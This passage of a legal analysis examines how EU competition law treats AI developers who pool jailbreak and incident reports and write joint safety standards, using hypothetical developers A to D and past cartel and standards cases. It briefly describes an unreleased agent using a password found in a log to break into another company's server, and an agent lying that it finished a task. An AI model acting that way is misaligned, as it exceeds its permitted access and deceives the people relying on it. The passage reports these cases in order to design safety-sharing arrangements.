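3. All lenders can get access without discrimination, in practice as well as on paper.

Like a register of bad borrowers, a record of attackers reduces uncertainty about outsiders more than about competitors. The Court also refused to infer from the register alone that lenders would jointly boycott certain borrowers, because it expected each lender to make its own decisions. A to D should likewise each decide how to treat suspicious accounts. But their market is concentrated, so they cannot rely on the judgment alone and have to show that their own exchange does not help them coordinate.

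The risk to outsiders was the main issue in a case about Irish car insurance. Insurance Ireland, an industry association, ran a database that helped insurers assess drivers and set premiums. Its users had 98% of the market. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments by Insurance Ireland*, the Commission took the preliminary view in 2021 that the association had arbitrarily delayed or denied access to non-members, which made it harder for insurers from other Member States to enter the Irish market.

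In June 2022 the Commission made the association's commitments binding for ten years, without finding an infringement. Insurers no longer have to join the association to use the database. An independent officer handles applications within a set time, rejected applicants can appeal, and the fee depends on costs and use.

A collection of jailbreaks could shut out AI developers in a similar way. If A, B and C learned of new attacks weeks before D did, business customers might come to see D's model as unsafe and leave. The risk grows with the collection's value and the participants' combined market share.

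The remedy is access on fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory terms. Participants can charge for access and require newcomers to contribute data. Security can justify refusing a developer if the same rules apply to everyone. For example, A to D could require applicants to store attack data on a monitored system, but they could not defend a rule that simply lets existing members choose whom to invite. The Forum's plan to share with other developers would reduce the risk of foreclosure, and would reduce it more if developers had a right to apply under published criteria than if the Forum selected whom to invite.

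### An exchange for A to D

Developers A to D should first agree on a narrow purpose for the exchange, which is to help developers prevent, detect and remedy dangerous failures of AI models and attacks on them. The contract should ban any other use of the data. "Improving AI safety" would be too broad a purpose, because almost any fact about a model could serve it.

E can act as the trustee, the independent third party that receives and processes the data. To keep E independent, the developers should split its costs by a published formula, and E's staff who work on the exchange should not do paid evaluations for any of those developers. E would treat the contents of each report as follows.

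| Contents of a report | What E does |
|---|---|
| Attack method and signs of the attack | Sends them to all participants, at once if urgent |
| Suspected attacker's accounts and IP addresses | Sends them only to the clean teams |
| Technical cause and repair | Sends them without the sender's name |
| Type of system affected | Uses broad categories, such as "agent with web access" |
| Number of incidents in released models | Publishes combined totals twice a year |
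| Name of the developer and model | Keeps them secret |
| Launch dates, prices, customers, training data or capability scores | Returns the report for the sender to remove them |

E returns the items in the last row because the European Commission says that the managers of a data pool should collect only what the pool's purpose requires. If E nevertheless received A's launch date and passed it on against A's instructions, A would normally not be liable unless it could reasonably have foreseen the disclosure and was prepared to accept the risk. E could be liable if it knowingly helped the developers collude.

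Each developer would receive the reports through a clean team, whose members have no part in the developer's commercial work, including decisions on releases, prices or product plans. This separation is harder for AI developers than for most companies, because the people who best understand an attack often also advise on when to release a model. The team can tell product engineers how to repair a flaw without showing them the report. If a developer has too few staff to separate these roles, it can hire an outside security firm.

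The Commission says that members of a data pool should in principle see only their own data and the aggregated data of others. This rule is meant to protect commercially sensitive information, which a jailbreak method usually is not. E can therefore share the method in full, although a literal reading of the rule would stop it from sending out individual attack reports. It can aggregate anything that would show how well one developer's products perform, and hold back details of incidents in an unreleased model until the developer releases it.

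An urgent alert would skip the delay, but the limits on its contents would still apply. The contract should define an urgent case, for example as an attack that is under way or that others could repeat within days. E should decide whether a case meets the definition, so that a developer cannot label information urgent just because it wants a rival to see it.

Any developer of general-purpose models could apply to join under the same security rules and fee formula as A to D. An officer at E would decide on applications within 30 days, and a panel independent of E and the members would hear appeals. E would also send urgent alerts to non-members whose models are at risk, since even a short delay could harm those developers.

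Participants would meet only when E was present and a competition lawyer had checked the agenda. E would circulate minutes within two days, so that anyone who notices sensitive information can object quickly. The exchange would end after two years unless E's records showed that it still served its purpose, and E would drop any data field that nobody had needed.

These records would also help if an authority found that the exchange restricted competition. A to D would then have to prove under Article 101(3) that each part of it was indispensable and that no less restrictive method would have worked. They would not have to prove that every customer benefited, because in *Asnef-Equifax* the Court of Justice of the European Union required only a favourable overall effect on consumers in the relevant markets.

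### One attack and one misbehaving agent

B discovers that criminals are using a new jailbreak to make its released model write ransomware, and finds that the jailbreak also works on D's open-weight model. B sends E a draft report with the text of the jailbreak and the criminals' IP addresses. The draft also mentions that a large bank has suspended its contract with B and that B will release its next model earlier than planned. E asks B to delete these last two points, and B does so.

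Within an hour E sends the alert, without B's name, to the clean teams at A, C and D and to other developers at risk. Because IP addresses can identify people, everyone must also comply with data protection law. C finds two of the addresses among its customers and blocks their accounts. A finds one, a university address used by thousands of people, and decides to monitor it instead. A and C make these decisions without consulting each other. E asks the recipients to keep the jailbreak secret for seven days so that all of them can repair their models, but nobody agrees to postpone a product.

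Misbehaving agents are harder to report safely. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* reports that unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models unexpectedly caused breaches of sensitive IT systems, after which OpenAI and more than 130 companies called for a coordinated response to AI security threats.

Suppose A's unreleased agent finds a password in a log file during a test and uses it to enter another company's server. A warns that company and reports the incident to E. Even without A's name on the report, B could identify A if it knows that C and D have no agent capable of this. B could then infer that A has a strong new model and perhaps that its launch will be late.

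E therefore splits the report. On the same day, it tells everyone to check that their test systems contain no working passwords and cannot reach outside servers. It withholds the account of what the agent did until A releases the model, or until it can combine the incident with similar ones from other developers.

Delaying the full account might make it harder for B to find a related flaw. If E thinks the others need the information urgently, it can send their clean teams the steps the agent took, without the model's scores or training stage. B might still guess that the agent was A's, but it would learn much less about A's plans.

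### Reports to authorities and sharing under NIS2

A may also have to report the incident to the authorities. Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. They must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A's password incident might not qualify if the agent did no damage.

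The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary exchange suits such near misses better than mandatory reporting. It warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange triggers a duty to report. Its members have an interest in keeping that duty narrow, but the warning is plausible, particularly if developers expect penalties for admitting small failures.

| | Exchange among A to D | Report under the AI Act | Arrangement under NIS2 |
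|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Other developers, through E | AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Other companies in the arrangement |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes, for serious incidents | No |
| Does it cover near misses? | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if they concern cybersecurity |
| Does Article 101 apply? | Yes | Not to the required report itself | Yes |

The AI Act protects trade secrets in a report to the AI Office, but A would lose that protection if it sent B a copy. The Act does not require A to inform B, so Article 101 applies to whatever A chooses to share. A's official report might name the model, describe its abilities and explain that A will delay the launch. A should therefore write a separate, shorter report for E.

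The NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for important sectors, is closer to what A to D want to do. Article 29 requires Member States to let companies exchange cybersecurity information voluntarily, including threats, near misses, vulnerabilities and signs of a break-in. It mainly concerns companies in the directive's sectors, such as cloud computing, but others can take part where relevant.

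Article 29 contains no exemption from competition law. The directive's recitals acknowledge that uncertainty about competition rules seems to have discouraged companies from sharing, but also state that sharing arrangements should comply with those rules. A to D could set up the cybersecurity part of their exchange under Article 29 and cite the directive as evidence that this part has a legitimate purpose. They would still need E, the clean teams and open access, as well as a separate justification for sharing failures unrelated to cybersecurity, such as an agent lying to its user about having finished a task.

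## The conditions for open and transparent standard setting

Developers A to D may learn enough from their incident exchange to write down what every developer should do. For example, after A's agent found a working password during a test, they might draft an isolation standard that prohibits working passwords on test systems and connections from those systems to outside servers.

Such a draft is a standardisation agreement, which the European Commission defines as one whose main aim is to set technical or quality requirements that products, production processes, services or methods may comply with. The definition also covers the terms for using a quality mark and applies to industry consortia and small groups of companies as well as recognised standards bodies. Calling the document "best practice" instead of a standard would therefore probably make no legal difference.

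The Commission thinks standards usually help competition, because they make products compatible, maintain quality and give customers information. They can still harm competition in four kinds of market.

| Market | AI example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Products or services the standard applies to | Access to general-purpose models | Developers use the meetings to coordinate prices or output |
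| Technology | Software that isolates agents during tests | Makers of other isolation software lose their customers |
| Standard development | Organisations that write AI safety standards | One organisation displaces the others |
| Testing and certification | Evaluations by institutes such as E | Only one institute may certify models |

### The four conditions

A standard generally falls outside Article 101(1) if it meets four conditions:

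- all competitors in the affected markets can take part in choosing it;
- the procedure for adopting it is transparent;
- nobody has to comply with it;
- everyone can get effective access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

Developers need to rely on these conditions only if their standard could give someone market power. According to the European Commission, a standard cannot have restrictive effects without market power, and such effects are most unlikely where several voluntary standards compete. The conditions also do not protect a restriction by object, such as a price-fixing agreement disguised as a standard.

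Open participation includes a fair say in the result. The Commission expects objective and non-discriminatory procedures for allocating votes, but it prescribes no formula. If A to D voted in proportion to their market shares, A and B would hold 60 of the 74 votes (81%) and could adopt any standard over the objections of C and D.

One vote per company would be fairer, but a bloc could still control the outcome. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) describes how American makers of steel electrical conduit formed a cartel inside a fire-safety standards body. They told their members to vote against plastic conduit regardless of its merits. A to D could guard against such a bloc by requiring separate majorities among large developers, small developers and independent evaluators.

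The procedure is transparent only if outsiders can learn in good time about planned, current and finished work, so publishing only the final text is not enough. A to D could announce each project, publish drafts and allow time for comments. They should still keep results from unreleased models out of the published minutes, which competitors will read.

A to D can easily give access to the isolation standard by putting the text online. A standard built around a test with secret questions is harder to share, because if the questions were published, developers could train their models on them. E could keep the questions and run the test for any developer on the same terms. The Commission has not said whether this arrangement would count as effective access, but it would at least let every developer show that its model complies.

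Patents matter less for AI safety standards than for telecommunications standards, because most AI safety standards concern ways of testing and reporting. If a standard requires a patented technique, the Commission expects the owner to promise in writing, before the group adopts the standard, to license the patent to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The promise must be irrevocable, and the licence can be free. Participants should also disclose relevant patents in good faith, so that the group can make an informed choice.

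### Closed groups and early drafts

The main precedent on closed membership concerns X/Open, a group of computer manufacturers that developed common standards for Unix software in the 1980s. The members decided by simple majority whom to admit. In 1986 the Commission found that this restricted competition, even though X/Open would publish its standards. Outsiders could not influence the standards or gain the know-how that members acquired by writing them. Only members could start to implement a standard before its adoption.

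The Commission nevertheless exempted the agreement until November 1990. It accepted that the group would have become hard to manage, and might have failed to agree on anything, if every willing company had been entitled to join. The group's willingness to release its results as quickly as possible was essential to the decision. Tech Monitor reported that X/Open later formed advisory councils of users and software vendors as a public check on its work. The user council included British Airways and the Commission.

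AI developers can use the same reasoning when they assess their own agreements. Under the current Guidelines, limited participation may be harmless in three situations:

- several standards or standards bodies compete;
- the group could not have adopted the standard, or would have been unlikely to, with more participants;
- the limit is temporary and speeds up the work, and all competitors can get involved at major milestones.

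A, B and C could therefore spend six weeks on a first draft of the isolation standard without D. Strictly, this would fail the condition of open participation, because the European Commission also applies it to preparatory groups. The three would have to assess their agreement on its own facts, but they would have a good case if D could still change the draft before its adoption. Their case would be much weaker if they worked alone for a year and then gave D two weeks to comment.

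### When a standard fails a condition

A standard that fails one condition, or even all four, is not presumed to restrict competition. The European Commission says standards bodies remain free to use other rules that comply with competition law. The developers must then assess the standard's likely effects, starting with whether members may still develop alternatives and sell products that do not comply with the standard. A standard that covers only minor features of a product causes less concern than one that defines most of it.

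If D cannot obtain the isolation standard, or has to pay far more for it than A does, D may lose customers who insist on compliance. This would do less harm if those customers also accepted other standards. The more the standard is likely to affect the market, the more important it is that competitors can help shape it.

The relevant market share is that of the products based on the standard. This figure may not be known early on, but if the companies developing a standard also sell products that will use it, the Commission accepts their market shares as a proxy. For A, B and C the figure would be 70%. A high share does not prove harm, because a standard often works better the more companies use it. An isolation standard that covered only 5% of the market would leave most unsafe tests unchanged.

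Discrimination between members or applicants can also restrict competition. The Commission gives the example of a standards body that excludes companies that license technology but make no products. The body may therefore miss better technology. A to D would run a similar risk if they admitted only model developers and so excluded a company that makes isolation software.

### Three industry processes

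The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists identifying best practices and supporting standards among the Forum's core mandates. In November 2026, for example, the Forum proposed a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

Only companies that build or deploy frontier models can join the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. This would admit a developer a few months behind the leaders but not one that is two years behind. According to the Forum's *Membership*, as it stood in September 2024, members must also publish guidelines on managing risks, support safety research and contribute money for at least three years.

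Strict membership criteria can be lawful. In 2009 the Commission accepted commitments from the International Association of Classification Societies, whose members inspect ships. The association kept its membership criteria strict but removed unnecessary barriers, so that any technically competent society could join. The Forum could defend its safety criteria on similar grounds. Its capability and funding criteria would be harder to defend if its practices became the industry norm, because smaller developers would then have to follow rules they had no vote on.

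Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would be separate from the Forum. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies are modelling it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. The new body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. No launch had been reported by early December 2026.

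The three companies had not settled the membership rules, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. They did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, but the standards could apply to those companies later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that these rivals would have no part in writing the standards. If that happened, the authority would have the same problem as X/Open, and the problem would be more serious if the authority could also penalise companies that did not comply.

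李 also reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. That encouragement would not protect them under Article 101.

The plan to certify auditors affects a separate market. The European Commission warns that giving one body the exclusive right to test compliance may restrict competition, although the need to recover large start-up costs can justify this for a time. Fees should then be reasonable and proportionate to the cost of the tests. In a 1995 decision about crane hire in the Netherlands, the Commission suggested that even a ban on using uncertified subcontractors might not harm competition if the certification system was completely open, independent and transparent, and accepted equivalent guarantees from other systems. The new authority could apply this by recognising auditors that another competent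 body has already approved.

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open standards for AI agents, has a much wider membership. It launched in December 2025 and had 305 members by October 2026, including a bank, a philanthropic foundation, software companies and research institutions. Members belong to tiers such as Gold, Silver and Associate. Wide membership alone does not meet the condition of open participation. If only the top tiers could vote on a specification, a start-up in a lower tier could have little influence.

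| Condition | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open participation | No, because of the membership criteria | Doubtful for some rivals | Probably, depending on voting rights |
| Transparent procedure | Partly, since it publishes finished briefs and reports | Not settled | Depends on how early outsiders see drafts |
| No duty to comply | Probably, for its published practices | Not settled | Probably |
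| Effective access | Yes, for its published practices | Not settled | Probably, given its commitment to open standards |

The Forum's failure to meet the participation condition probably causes little harm while its practices remain optional. The planned authority has more to decide, and its founders could avoid much of the risk by giving other developers a vote before adopting the first standard. Competition between the authority and the Forum is unlikely to help, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back both.

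### Standards that bind their members

The rule that compliance should be voluntary suits a standard for connecting AI agents, because each developer gains customers by making its agents compatible with other products. But a voluntary safety standard may achieve little, because testing takes time and money, and much of the benefit goes to people who are not customers. If one developer spends four weeks on a test that a competitor skips, the competitor can launch four weeks earlier.

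The European Commission says that making a standard compulsory for the industry is "in principle not indispensable". A binding standard that restricts competition will therefore normally not qualify for exemption under Article 101(3). The Commission also says that binding members to make only compliant products significantly increases the risk of harm to competition, and can in some circumstances restrict competition by object.

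Both statements draw on a dispute over video recorders. In 1975 Philips and several German electronics companies, including Grundig and Blaupunkt, agreed to follow the technical standards of Philips's VCR system. This let customers play a cassette on machines from different manufacturers. But the companies also had to make and sell only VCR equipment, so none could offer Sony's rival system. A company that left the agreement lost its licences to the others' patents, while the others kept their licences to that company's patents.

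Philips argued that exclusivity was a fair return for free licences and the only way to establish its system on the market. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 December 1977* (1978) rejected this and found a restriction by object. The exclusivity shut out other systems, which might have been better, and Philips's strong market position made this more serious. The exclusivity was also unnecessary, because a promise from each company to follow the VCR standards when it made VCR equipment would have been enough to keep cassettes compatible. Philips's licences to other manufacturers contained no exclusivity.

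The companies could therefore have promised to follow the standard without promising to sell only products that complied with it. This distinction is harder to draw for AI safety, because a safety standard may apply to everything a developer sells. If A promises that all its agents will meet the standard, it also promises not to sell agents that fail to meet it. How much this restricts competition depends on what the standard requires.

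The isolation standard governs how A tests its agents, so promising to follow it would not rule out any product or technology and would be much less restrictive than the VCR agreement. Requiring the agents themselves to reach a pass mark would be closer to that agreement, because A could not sell an agent that scored below the mark, even to a customer who accepted the risk.

| Promise by A, B and C | Risk | Reason |
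|---|---|---|
| "If we say that an agent meets the standard, it will." | Low | Each can still sell other agents |
| "We will state whether each new agent meets the standard." | Fairly low | Informs customers and limits no sales |
| "We will test every agent in an isolated system." | Moderate | Binds the members but rules out no type of agent |
| "We will release no agent that fails the joint test." | High | Keeps products off the market |
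| "We will sell only agents that use A's safety system." | Very high | Shuts out other technologies, as in the VCR agreement |
| "We will press cloud companies to drop agents that do not comply." | Very high | Tries to exclude competitors |

The last promise would resemble one of the Commission's examples of a restriction by object, in which a manufacturers' association sets a standard and presses others not to market products that do not meet it. Even a formally voluntary standard can therefore be unlawful if the developers who set it try to force it on D.

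### Whether a duty to comply can be indispensable

A, B and C's best argument for a binding standard is that the VCR case concerned compatibility. Once enough companies use a compatibility standard, others have a commercial reason to join them. However, companies may abandon a safety standard even after it is widely used, because each developer gains by skipping a test that its rivals still run. A duty to comply may then be the only way to get the standard's benefit.

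The words "in principle" leave some room for this argument. The European Commission accepts in its chapter on standard terms (contract terms that many companies in an industry share) that compulsory use may be indispensable in specific cases. It is also more lenient towards sustainability standards that bind their participants, subject to separate conditions. But the chapter on technical and quality standards contains no similar exception, so A, B and C would need strong evidence.

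The best evidence would come from trying a voluntary standard first. If records showed that members repeatedly cut their tests short when a rival was about to launch, A, B and C could argue that a voluntary standard does not work. A general fear of a race would not be enough, and they would also have to explain why publishing each member's compliance would not solve the problem.

They could make the duty less restrictive by limiting it to the isolation of tests, leaving each member free to adopt stricter methods, and ending it after two years unless it still served its purpose. Any member should be able to leave on reasonable notice without losing access to the standard, which the companies in the VCR agreement could not do. D and the other developers would remain free to ignore the safety rule, which would preserve some competition but leave 30% of the market outside the rule.

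US law may be more permissive. Hovenkamp writes that members of a standards body may agree not to deploy a product that the body has identified as unsafe. US courts judge genuine standard setting under the rule of reason and nearly always approve a reasonable process. But he thinks courts are unlikely to uphold an agreement simply to restrain innovation. In the EU, an agreement not to deploy a product identified as unsafe would probably have to satisfy Article 101(3).

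### Giving a voluntary standard more force

Developers can also make a standard effective without promising each other that they will comply. A certification mark gives customers a simple way to choose compliant products, and a developer that does not want the mark can still sell its agents. Insurers can add pressure, and Hovenkamp notes that some refuse to cover products that do not meet approved standards. Each insurer should decide this independently, because an agreement among insurers would raise a separate problem under Article 101.

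Public pledges are another option. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development, in December 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the text, and the negotiations lasted about two months. Companies that negotiate and sign the same document may well have an agreement under Article 101, even if each says it makes its pledge alone. But broad principles restrict little if each company decides how to apply them. The risk would rise if the signatories later met to agree on what the principles required of their next models.

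A promise to a customer can be much more specific. A bank that buys access to A's agents could require A to follow the isolation standard and let E check that it does. A would owe this to the bank, not to B or C, and the bank could end the contract if A broke this duty. If enough large customers independently asked for the same term, B would have a commercial reason to follow the standard too.

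## How safety standards can exclude open-weight and smaller developers

A developer can lose customers by not meeting a voluntary standard. Suppose developers A, B and C publish a safety standard, and large companies in the EU start to buy only from developers that meet it. Another developer, D, may lose those customers because the standard requires something its kind of model cannot do, because compliance takes a much larger share of its revenue than of A's, or because its rivals control the testing. D's loss does not by itself make the standard unlawful, since a safety standard should exclude unsafe products. But the standard may be unlawful if it excludes products only because they are different.

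### A requirement that only some designs can meet

In Example 1 of Chapter 7 of the Guidelines, a standards body publishes safety standards that its industry widely uses, and most competitors help to write them. A newcomer has developed a product that the body's own technical committee recognises as performing as well as the others, but the body writes the standard in a way that excludes it without objective justification. The European Commission thinks this standard is likely to restrict competition and unlikely to qualify for exemption under Article 101(3). It would reduce innovation and variety, and customers would probably gain no more from it than from a neutral standard.

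An equivalent AI rule could require every developer to monitor all use of its models and be able to withdraw any model within 24 hours. A, B and C can do both because they run their models on their own servers. D's customers download its model and run it on their own computers, so D cannot see what they do or delete their copies. D could comply only by keeping the weights of future models secret, which would remove the main difference between its product and its rivals'.

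D's position is weaker than the newcomer's in one respect, because the technical committee had already accepted that the newcomer's product was equivalent, whereas D would have to show that an unmonitored model can be as safe as a monitored one.

### How well developers can protect open-weight models

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why this is difficult. Anyone who has the weights can switch off the filters around a model or fine-tune it (train it further) to remove the safeguards inside it. Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only make removing it take more effort.

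Being able to withdraw a model is also valuable. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month.

A developer can partly replace monitoring by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on filtered data that resisted attempts to restore knowledge related to biological threats for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. They resisted better than the comparison models in all but one case, and harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge.

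Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues report that it seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also unclear whether filtering can limit hacking skills without damaging the closely related skills that defenders need.

Whether the rule is justified may therefore depend on the danger it addresses. If D can prove that its filtered model gives no more help with biological weapons than A's monitored one, a monitoring rule meant to prevent that help has no objective justification. A could reply that the power to withdraw a model also protects against dangers that nobody has tested for. That argument is serious for the most capable models but weak for a small model that can do little harm.

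D has less to offer in place of monitoring when the risk is hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. A, B and C could probably justify a strict rule for models above a certain level of hacking skill, but a strict rule for every model would be harder to justify because the European Commission says a standard should cover no more than its aims require.

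### Self-protection or real risk

The Trump administration, like Hanley and Rao, accused the leading companies of using safety to protect themselves when they requested antitrust exemptions. A rule that only closed models can meet would draw the same accusation.

Researchers and public bodies, as well as companies that sell closed models, reply that the risk is real. Casper and colleagues, for example, work mostly at universities, non-profits and public institutes, and value open weights for research and for spreading power more widely. The UK AI Security Institute also says that open-weight models reduce market concentration, but warns that people can remove their safeguards quickly and cheaply. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* says the February 2026 International AI Safety Report found misuse of these models particularly hard to prevent and trace.

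In Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Ozcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that a single major misuse could end openness. They want standards with clear thresholds for releasing weights, partly to protect open models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that no such standard is in common use and proposes tiered release based on a rigorous risk assessment.

This evidence gives A, B and C good grounds for a rule against releasing the weights of models with specific dangerous abilities, but much weaker grounds for a rule against releasing any weights. Because there is no established standard, their standard could become the norm before anyone has tested the alternatives, which makes it more important that D helps write it.

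### Requirements based on performance

A prescriptive standard specifies the method developers must use, while a performance-based standard specifies only the result they must achieve. The rule on monitoring and withdrawal is prescriptive. A, B and C could replace it with a performance-based rule that a skilled team with four weeks and €100,000 must not be able to get substantial help from the model in making a biological weapon.

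A and D would then face different attacks but have to achieve the same result. The team would attack A's model through its API, with A's monitoring switched on. It would receive D's weights and could spend the money on fine-tuning them. A might pass because it detects the team and blocks its accounts, while D might pass because its model never learned the relevant biology.

The details of such a test can still favour one side. No open-weight model would pass if the team could fine-tune without limit, but if the team could not fine-tune at all, D might pass with safeguards that a real attacker would remove in an afternoon. The team's time and budget should match what real attackers are likely to have, and A, B and C should publish their reasons for choosing the figures.

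The European Commission says that technology-neutral standards can bring larger benefits in some circumstances, but it accepts that a single technical solution may sometimes be best, provided that the standards body chooses it without discrimination. A prescriptive rule may therefore be reasonable where nobody can yet measure the result reliably. A, B and C could make such a rule fairer by adding the words "or any other measure that an independent evaluator finds equally effective".

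D might satisfy that clause by releasing its model in stages. It could offer the model through an API for three months, watch for unexpected uses and publish the weights only if it found no serious problem. Once it published the weights, D could no longer withdraw the model, so a staged release would not fully replace A's safeguards.

### The same bill for A and D

Even a neutral test can be much harder for a small developer to afford. Suppose again that customers spend €10 billion a year on model access, so A's 35% share is worth €3.5 billion and D's 4% share €400 million. Suppose also that the standard requires a €5 million evaluation of every new model, and that each company releases four models a year and makes a 10% profit before paying for evaluations. All these figures are invented.

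| | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €3,500 million | €400 million |
| Four evaluations | €20 million | €20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.6% | 5% |
| Profit before evaluations | €350 million | €40 million |
| Cost as a share of that profit | 6% | 50% |

A could recover the cost with a price rise few customers would notice, but D would have to raise its prices by about 5% or give up half its profit.

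Charging A and D the same price for the same test is not discrimination. If only the €5 million evaluation can find dangerous flaws, D has no right to a cheaper and worse one. But if the full evaluation adds little safety for a minor update, requiring it burdens D for little benefit. A standard that required it only for models with substantially greater abilities might apply to only one of D's four releases, which would cut D's cost to €5 million, or 1.25% of its revenue.

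Some safety costs depend on the size of the model, so they burden small developers less. One filtering method that Casper and colleagues describe took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents. A performance-based standard would let D choose such a method over a more expensive one.

The four developers could also split the cost in proportion to revenue. Their 16 evaluations would cost €80 million, about 1.1% of their combined revenue of €7.4 billion. D would pay €4.3 million, and A would pay €37.8 million, nearly twice the cost of A's own tests. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's advice that an exclusive tester's fees should be proportionate to the cost of testing. It would be safer to split the cost of developing the test in proportion to revenue and charge each company the actual cost of its own evaluations.

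### Control of certification

D also depends on whoever runs the tests. If E were the only approved evaluator and always tested A's and B's models first, D could lose months of sales even if its model passed easily.

SCK, a private Dutch foundation, certified crane-hire firms and protected these customers by forbidding them to hire extra cranes from uncertified firms. In *Stichting Certificatie Kraanverhuurbedrijf (SCK) and Federatie van Nederlandse Kraanbedrijven (FNK) v Commission* (1997), the Court of First Instance upheld the Commission's finding that this ban restricted competition. SCK put its share of the market at about 37%.

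SCK's certification system was not fully open. For more than four years, firms outside the trade association FNK paid roughly three times as much as its members to take part, and only firms established in the Netherlands could join FNK. SCK also refused to accept equivalent guarantees, including those of public authorities. It later offered to recognise other private certificates, but the Commission pointed out that none existed.

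SCK argued that the ban was essential because, without it, a customer who chose a certified firm might get an uncertified crane. The Court of First Instance held that this argument could not justify the ban in a system closed in these ways. It also quoted the minutes of a 1983 meeting at which one participant welcomed the idea of certification because it should affect prices.

A, B and C would run a similar risk if they agreed not to build uncertified models into their products. Their position would be much better if D could get a certificate on the same terms, and if the certifier accepted equivalent test results from a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute. If it accepted only certificates from rival certifiers, that would not help D unless such certifiers existed.

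### Fair membership

The European Commission's 2009 ship inspection case provides a model for fair membership rules. The Commission was concerned that the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) might have kept other inspection societies out of its membership and working groups and denied them access to its technical documents (*Commission paves way for more competition in ship classification market*, 2009). The Commission ended the case without deciding whether IACS had broken the law, but it could fine IACS up to 10% of its turnover if IACS broke the commitments it had made.

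The commitments in IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification* take account of an applicant's size. A society needs enough staff for the number of ships it inspects, not a fixed number. An AI standards body could similarly require the size of a developer's safety team to be in proportion to its models and customers. A society that meets every criterion except a record of contributing to the joint work can join immediately, and gets a vote after three years of satisfactory contributions. IACS must give written reasons for its membership decisions, and applicants can appeal to an independent board.

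The rules for non-members may be even more useful to D. Non-member societies can join the working groups with the same information as members, use the published technical rules for free, and ask an accredited outside auditor to check whether they meet IACS's quality requirements. IACS's governing council has no say in the audit. Under similar rules, D could prove its compliance without joining a body that its rivals control.

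IACS members must be independent of the companies that build and own ships, a criterion that would not work for AI developers because A, B and C would be writing rules for their own products. They have more reason than a ship inspector to favour one design, so an AI standards body would need stronger protection for outsiders. It could still require its certifiers to be independent of developers.

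### When exclusion is a restriction by object

In all these situations, an authority would normally have to examine the standard's effects, unless developers used the standard as part of a wider plan to exclude competitors. The European Commission's examples of such plans include pressure on others not to sell products that do not comply with the standard, and collusion among established producers to keep a new technology out of an existing standard.

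Makers of insulated pipes for district heating used standards against a competitor, according to the Commission's 1998 decision *Pre-insulated pipes*. One of the makers, Løgstør, had developed a continuous process that cut production costs by 15% to 20%. Other producers wanted to keep the old technical norms, which required a thicker casing and more foam. In 1993 a senior official at ABB, the largest producer, warned that accepting the new process would shrink the value of the market and that "none of us will become richer". ABB was preparing its own version of the process, and told its sales companies to speak against Løgstør's pipes until that version was ready.

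The producers also fixed prices and divided up contracts. When a Swedish outsider, Powerpipe, won a large German contract in 1995, they agreed not to supply the project and to try to cut off Powerpipe's supply of plastic. The Commission treated the misuse of standards and the boycott as parts of a single cartel.

Suppose D develops a way to make open weights resist tampering, and E confirms that it works. If A, B and C agree to keep it out of the standard until they have a similar method of their own, they restrict competition by object. If they reject it because their tests show that it fails against well-funded attackers, they are doing what a standards body should do. Their internal messages may be the best evidence of why they excluded it.

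Whether the developers may put pressure on D's customers also depends on what they agree to do. A may tell a bank why it thinks monitoring matters. A, B and C may publish accurate test results for every model, including their own, and ask the government for a law. But if they agree to tell cloud companies that anyone who hosts D's model will get A, B and C's new models late, they are using the standard to shut D out. If they agreed to persuade D's largest customers to leave, that could also shut D out, even without a threat. If A acted alone, Article 101 would not apply, though Article 102 might if A were dominant.

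### What D would have to prove

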